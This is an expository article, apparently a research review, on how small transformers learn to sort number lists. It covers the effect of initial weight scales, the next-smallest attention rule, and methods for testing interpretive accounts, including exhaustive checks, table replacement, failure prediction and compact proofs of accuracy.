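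### What decides between one stage and two

Only the random starting weights differed between these models, and Gatmiry and colleagues found that they could control the outcome through the size of those weights. They trained 100 models per setting on lists of 16 numbers up to 128:

| Scale of starting weights, first layer | Scale, second layer | Two-stage models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26% |
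| 0.01 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0% |

Their explanation is that larger starting weights produce larger initial gradients, so the layer that starts larger develops structure first. If the first layer learns to sort before the second contributes, changing the second would do little to reduce the loss. The idle second layer in single-stage models is consistent with this account. Following both layers through the first few hundred steps would test it more directly.

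Changing both scales together had a less regular effect. With very small starting weights, about half of the models became two-stage, and with very large ones, nearly all became single-stage. Between these extremes, the favoured solution varied from scale to scale. The length of the training lists also had an irregular effect, unlike the range of numbers and the width of the residual stream.

Four-layer models showed the same sensitivity. With equal starting scales, none of 50 models could sort with the first attention layer alone, although one layer is enough for the task. When the researchers halved the starting scale of the later layers, 14 of the 50 could. The layers a model needed always came first, so a model that didn't need every layer could sort without the last one. The rest of the two-layer account didn't fully apply, and the researchers found no clear division of gaps among the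 four layers.

The choice between one stage and two also affects how well models sort longer lists. After training on 16 numbers, two-stage models sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, while single-stage models failed if they had one head but not if they had two. At eight times the training length, where the numbers lie closer together, the first layer of the single-stage models gave noticeable attention to 8.7 tokens on average, compared with 3.1 in the two-stage models. But a second stage isn't always necessary. Huang and colleagues trained ten one-layer, one-head models on lists of up to 50 numbers from a range of 150, and all ten sorted more than 90% of lists with 101 to 150 numbers. This may be because small gaps were common in their longer training lists. However, *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) reports that sorting failed beyond four times the training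 length with every type of attention tested. Awasthi and Gupta's ordinary models also failed on lists of 100 numbers, but additional training on finding successors and on lists with more repeats raised their accuracy to 92.6%. The architecture itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since Daneshmand's *In-Context Learning for Discrete Optimal Transport* (2026) proves that transformers with softmax attention can approximately sort lists of any length.

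## Testing how much of the accuracy the account explains

A band above the diagonal of the QK circuit and a copying diagonal in the OV circuit show that a model has the parts the next-smallest rule needs, but not how much of its accuracy comes from them. The six tests below address that question, ordered roughly from the weakest evidence for the rule to the strongest.

| Test | Who ran it on a sorting model | What a pass leaves open |
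|---|---|---|
| Beat the best guess without attention | Bagiński and Kolly | How attention helps |
| Check every possible list | Qi and Zhong, with one ordering of each | Which method the model uses |
| Compare the most-attended number with the output | Gatmiry and colleagues | What corrects misplaced attention |
| Replace the learned tables with simpler ones | Huang and colleagues, in part | Whether the simpler version is as confident as the model |
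| Predict failures, then test them | McDougall; Gatmiry and colleagues | Failures that nobody thought to look for |
| Prove a minimum accuracy from the weights | Apparently nobody | How far the true accuracy exceeds the bound |

### The score without attention

Without attention, a model's best strategy is to guess the next integer, which is right with probability $K/N$, or about 20% for ten numbers drawn from 51.

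Positional embeddings don't raise this floor. Suppose $M$ numbers in the range are larger than the one just written, and $m$ of them are in the list. The next gap is then $g$ with probability

$$\frac{\binom{M-g}{m-1}}{\binom{M}{m}}$$

This never increases with $g$, so the next integer remains the best guess at every output position. The position only helps the model estimate how likely that guess is to be correct.

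The floor depends heavily on the format. It is 12.5% for 16 numbers drawn from 128 but 67% for ten numbers drawn from 15, so 80% accuracy on single predictions would mean little in Qi and Zhong's task. Accuracy on whole lists avoids this problem, because the guesser correctly sorts only the list that starts at the bottom of the range and has no gaps.

Bagiński and Kolly studied models with no attention layer on the sorting task, so the accuracy floor can be measured as well as calculated. Any model that sorts successfully will exceed this floor, including one that sorts by counting.

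A model can be more accurate on average than a guesser that always outputs the next integer, yet do worse on particular inputs. When a list contains every number in the range, the next integer is always correct. Gatmiry and colleagues tested their models on lists up to that length, and the single-stage models with one head failed on lists that the guesser would sort perfectly.

### Checking every list

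Qi and Zhong tested each of their models on 4,000 random lists and 4,000 harder ones. If a model sorts all 4,000 random lists correctly, its error rate on such lists is probably below 0.075%. It could still have rare failures, such as the two that turned up in their counting model only after a million more lists.

The model sorted all 3,003 possible sets of ten numbers without repeats. A single run checks all ten predictions for a set, because the input includes the correct sorted half. If all ten are right, the model will also sort that input on its own, since each number it writes will match the one supplied in the test.

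But the test covered only one of the 3.6 million orderings of each set. That would be enough in a one-layer model without positional embeddings. Qi and Zhong's model has them, so extending the result to all orderings depends on their finding that a key's position barely affects either the attention scores or what the head adds to the logits.

To see how small the effect must be, take the condition for the correct number $y$ to beat another output $o$ after $x$, and multiply it by the denominator of the softmax, which is always positive:

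$$\sum_t e^{s(x,t)}\, m_t > 0, \qquad m_t = \text{OV}[t,y] - \text{OV}[t,o] + D[x,y] - D[x,o]$$

The sum runs over all visible tokens, and a number that is visible twice counts twice. Let $P$ be the total of the positive terms and $Q$ the total size of the negative ones, so that $y$ wins if $P > Q$. If moving a number within the shuffled half changes its score by at most $\Delta$, each term grows or shrinks by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta}$. So $y$ wins in every ordering if

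$$\frac{P}{Q} > e^{2\Delta}$$

With $\Delta = 0.3$, for example, $P$ would have to be more than 1.8 times $Q$. Qi and Zhong say position has a minimal effect but don't compare that effect with this margin. Their evidence makes success on all orderings likely but doesn't prove it.

The alternative is to run the model on all 11 billion inputs. With about 15,000 weights and 22 tokens per input, this would take roughly $7 \times 10^{15}$ arithmetic operations, about fifty times the roughly $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ that *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* reports for a similar check of a maximum-finding model. A single modern GPU could still run the full check.

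Even a complete check establishes only that the model sorts. A lookup table with the right answers would pass it too.

### Comparing attention with output

If attention selects the next number and the output weights copy it, the most-attended number and the output should agree, including when both are wrong. Each prediction falls into one of four groups:

| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
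| **Attention peaks on the right number** | The rule explains the success | A later step spoils a correct selection |
| **Attention peaks on another number** | A later step corrects the selection | The rule explains the error if the output is the attended number |

In the two-stage models of Gatmiry and colleagues, attention peaks on the right number about 99.5% of the time in the second layer and 86% in the first. If a model copied the number at the peak and its errors were independent, it would correctly sort 92% of 16-number lists using the second layer, but only 9% using the first. Selection by the second layer thus accounts for most of the accuracy on whole lists, but some other part of the model must correct the errors in roughly one list in twelve.

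In an attention-only model, that part could be the entries beside the OV diagonal, which favour the smaller of two close numbers. Nobody seems to have published the four counts for a one-layer attention-only sorter, although computing them takes only one pass over a test set.

Proving that attention causes the output requires an intervention, such as redirecting the attention as Gatmiry and colleagues did, because agreement alone isn't enough.

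### Replacing the learned tables

A more demanding test is to replace the learned QK and OV circuits with simple tables that follow the rule, then measure accuracy and loss. No published study seems to have done this for an attention-only sorter.

Replacing both the QK and OV circuits with ideal versions would not test the account, because the result is a hand-written sorting program that sorts every list whatever the trained model did. Replacing only the QK circuit can also mislead. In a counting model, each OV row peaks at the attended number, so an ideal QK circuit would make that model follow the next-smallest rule.

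Simplifying the tables should preserve what the model learned and remove only what would be noise if the account were correct. In each QK row, researchers could fit a straight line to the scores above the query and replace all the other scores with their average. In the OV circuit, they could average the entries along each line parallel to the diagonal. A counting model simplified this way would fail if its OV circuit were also reduced to the diagonal, because its nearly level QK rows would stay level. Researchers should also check whether the simplified model makes the same mistakes as the original, since any correct sorting program would match the original's successes.

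Huang and colleagues came closest to this test when they rewrote a one-layer sorter with an MLP as a short program. After removing unneeded connections, their procedure tries to replace each learned table with a pattern from a library, and keeps the replacement if the program still agrees with the model nearly as often as before. The library contains diagonals, shifted diagonals and steadily rising or falling scores, but no pattern that favours the smallest key above the query. None of the patterns fitted the sorter's attention table, but this isn't evidence against the rule because the library didn't include it.

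The library did include an operation that keeps only the largest entry of a vector, much as the sorter's MLP does. That operation didn't fit either, perhaps because the MLP must also end the output when no larger number is left.

The threshold for success, agreement on 90% of inputs, is strict because the program has to match the model at every output position, and the lists average about 75 numbers. If disagreements were independent, 90% agreement on whole lists would require about 99.9% agreement on single predictions. The learned tables were very similar across ten random starts, with an average correlation of 0.96.

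### Exact programs and short programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) avoided the problem of incomplete agreement by constraining a transformer during training so that each head reads a fixed set of variables and attends to exactly one token. They could then convert the trained model into Python code that behaves identically, and in that sense the code explains all of the model's accuracy.

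However, their best sorting program had 1,503 lines, or 635 after they removed redundant code. They used a debugger to trace one pair of heads that carries a token from an early position to later ones and a token from a late position to earlier ones. Such tracing helps in following a single example, but it is far from giving a rule that a person could state in a sentence.

The program of Huang and colleagues has only four lines before the final softmax. This count isn't directly comparable with the one for Friedman and colleagues' program, because one of the four lines refers to a table of more than 22,500 attention scores, while Friedman and colleagues write out their tables as branches in the code. The short program becomes an explanation only once someone describes the pattern in that table, as the next-smallest rule does. A good account has to be both short and accurate, and each program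 meets one of these requirements better than the other.

### Failures at large gaps and in consecutive runs

A rule that explains a model should also help to find the lists that the model gets wrong. For example, McDougall's two-head model fails on large gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list. About 4.5% of lists of ten numbers from 51 contain a gap of 20 or more, so a random test set of reasonable size would include some.

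Gatmiry and colleagues tested both extremes by training models on lists of 4 to 64 numbers drawn from a range of 256, with 50 random starts for each length.

The test for small gaps used lists that contained a run of consecutive integers, with the remaining numbers drawn from outside the run. Only predictions inside the run were scored. Two-stage models trained on lists of at least 12 numbers made no errors at any run length. Single-stage models trained on lists of 32 numbers scored 0.89 when the whole list was consecutive, or three or four errors per list, so they would almost never sort such a list completely. Single-stage models trained on lists of 64 numbers scored 1.00. A fully consecutive list of 32 numbers has a chance of about $10^{-39}$ of appearing in training, so the two-stage models can't have learned those lists individually.

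The test for large gaps used lists with one empty interval each and scored only the prediction across that interval. Every model handled gaps up to some size and failed abruptly beyond it. The limit was lower for models trained on longer lists, and two-stage models usually handled larger gaps than single-stage models trained on lists of the same length.

The next-smallest rule, as a softmax carries it out, accounts for the abruptness. Suppose only one larger number is left, at gap $g$, and its score is $-a(g-1)$, while $n$ other visible tokens each score $-m$. The correct number then gets the share

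$$\frac{1}{1 + n\,e^{a(g-1)-m}}$$

which falls to one half at

$$g^* = 1 + \frac{m - \ln n}{a}$$

With the made-up scores from the worked example ($a = 1$, $m = 20$) and 19 other tokens, the share is 96% at a gap of 15, 51% at 18 and 5% at 21. A model can therefore look fully reliable at one gap and fail when the gap is a few units larger.

The formula also gives a reason why training on one kind of gap weakens the other. A steeper slope separates close numbers better, but it pushes distant numbers down to the level of the wrong tokens sooner:

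| Slope $a$ | Guaranteed attention on the next number, however crowded the larger ones | Gap at which the last number gets half the attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 35 |
| 1 | 63% | 18 |
| 2 | 86% | 9.5 |

The middle column assumes that the wrong tokens get no attention. A model could avoid the trade-off by lowering those tokens' scores further, or by making its rows steep near the diagonal and flatter beyond it, but either change seldom lowers the training loss when large gaps are rare. The models of Gatmiry and colleagues also have MLPs and a second attention layer, so the formula can explain the shape of their failures but not their exact limits.

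A result from Huang and colleagues may have the same cause. Their one-layer, one-head sorter got 97.8% of lists right at the lengths it was trained on, up to 50 numbers, and 100% at lengths from 51 to 150. Models rarely do better on inputs longer than those they were trained on. The numbers came from a range of 150, so a list of five has a mean gap of about 25, while a list of 100 has a mean gap of 1.5. The errors on shorter lists may well be failures at large gaps.

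### Imprecise training or the wrong rule

Few researchers would claim that a model attends to the smallest larger number in every possible list, since a single failure would disprove it. The model learns scores that rank the keys, and training makes the ranking precise only where precision lowers the loss. Failures at common gaps would therefore be much harder to reconcile with the rule than failures at rare gaps, which one would expect from an imprecise version of it.

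The training experiments support this reading. When Gatmiry and colleagues made small gaps more common, single-stage models learned to handle consecutive runs, and their limit for large gaps fell. But a model using a different method might also improve with practice, so the wrong outputs would be better evidence. At a large gap, attention should shift to numbers already written, and an attention-only model should repeat one of them. In a consecutive run, the model should skip ahead to a number slightly too large. An output that isn't in the list, like the 5 that Qi and Zhong's counting model wrote among the 9s, would suggest another method.

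An account is also incomplete if it leaves some of the model's successes unexplained. Qi and Zhong's model correctly sorts all nine lists with a gap of six, but the rule does not explain how.

The way researchers chose these tests also has a weakness. McDougall and Gatmiry and colleagues explained the failures by how rarely the gaps occur in training, which one can calculate without looking inside the model. A more convincing test would estimate $g^*$ from the QK circuit first and then measure where the model fails. If the estimates matched the measured failures across many models, the tables would have predicted something that the training data alone could not.

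### Proving a minimum accuracy

A proof covers the inputs that nobody thought to test. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* uses proofs to measure how good an explanation is. For 151 models that find the largest of four numbers, its researchers wrote computations that turn a model's weights into a guaranteed minimum accuracy:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average proved accuracy |
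|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 0.999 |
| Split the model into QK, OV and direct path, then check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 |
| Also use the finding that larger keys get more attention whatever the query | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the rest of the QK circuit | $2^{21}$ | 0.316 |

The models are equally accurate in every row. Only the proofs differ.

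The proof in the second row needs only three different numbers because every visible token adds its own term to the comparison between the correct output and a rival. If the largest number wins whenever all the other free places hold the same smaller number, whichever number in the input that is, it also wins when those places hold any mixture of smaller numbers. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. The proof also assumes the least favourable order of the tokens, so it does not have to test every ordering.

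The shorter proofs rely more on the researchers' interpretation. Wherever the interpretation leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst possible value. An ordinary ablation uses zero or an average instead, so it can miss a harmful combination that the proof has to allow for. When the researchers approximated the embedding, query and key matrices separately, the bound became useless because the small errors could in principle all add up. They also found no short description of the OV circuit that would let them avoid multiplying it out.

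A low bound may only mean that the proof can't rule out an unlikely combination of errors, so it doesn't show that the interpretation is wrong. But among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for models whose QK circuit was closer to the single pattern in the interpretation, so the bounds are some evidence of how well the interpretation fits a model.

### A bound for sorting

Awasthi and Gupta, as well as Daneshmand, proved that transformers can sort, but their proofs use hand-chosen weights. Nobody seems to have published a bound for a trained sorter. One should be easy to compute for the simplest kind, which has one head and no positional embeddings.

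For a given number just written, $x$, correct next number, $y$, and rival output, $o$, the sum $\sum_t e^{s(x,t)} m_t$ always includes the terms for the separator, $x$ and $y$. Every other number in the list adds a fixed amount, which is twice its term if it is smaller than $x$ and its term once if it is larger than $y$. The least favourable list therefore contains, besides $x$ and $y$, the $K-2$ numbers that add the least, which can be found in one pass through the vocabulary.

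If this lowest sum is positive, $y$ scores higher than $o$ in every list where $y$ follows $x$. If it is negative, the chosen numbers form a list that the model gets wrong. At the separator, the calculation works the same way with $K-1$ numbers larger than $y$. For ten numbers from 0 to 50, this means checking about 66,000 combinations instead of 12.8 billion sets.

If some pairs fail, counting every list that contains one as an error still gives a lower bound on accuracy. For example, at most 0.6% of lists contain a gap of 25 or more, so a model that passed on all other pairs would have a proved accuracy of at least 99.4%.

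Two heads complicate the calculation because each has its own softmax denominator, and their contributions no longer form a single sum. Taking the worst case for each head separately gives a looser bound. Layer normalisation before the unembedding also complicates the calculation, unless its learned shift is negligible.

This proof would establish the accuracy without relying on the next-smallest rule, because it works for any values in the tables. To test the rule, a proof would have to use only what the rule implies. Suppose the OV circuit copies all numbers equally and the direct path adds nothing. Then the model outputs $y$ if its attention score is higher than that of every larger number, and at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ higher than that of each number already written, because those numbers are visible twice. A researcher could check these conditions in the QK circuit, then allow for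 the worst effect of the real OV entries and the direct path. The accuracy still guaranteed would be the part that follows from the rule.

### Accuracy and loss

Accuracy depends only on which output has the highest logit, while the loss also depends on how much probability the correct output gets. For lists of ten numbers drawn from 51, guessing only from how often each gap occurs gives an average loss of about 2.4. The two-head baseline model of Urdshals and Urdshals has an average loss of about 0.037 after the first number, according to their figures for separate parts of the QK circuits.

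Matching that average by adding the assumption that the model always gives the correct number a probability of 96.4% would explain very little, because the model's losses are more than ten times as high at some rare gaps as at common ones. A proper test compares the predicted and actual losses one prediction at a time. To predict each loss, the account needs the slopes of the QK rows, the size of the OV entries and the direct path, none of which the rule specifies.

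An account can fully explain a model's accuracy without fully explaining its loss. For example, explaining the loss requires including the copy-suppressing head that Urdshals and Urdshals ablated, but explaining the accuracy doesn't. Similarly, Huang and colleagues judge a finished program by whether it picks the same outputs as the model, so a program can pass even if it is far more or far less confident than the model.

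A model with a low loss can still fail. Qi and Zhong's counting model had half the average loss of their model for lists without repeats, but only the counting model had known failures.
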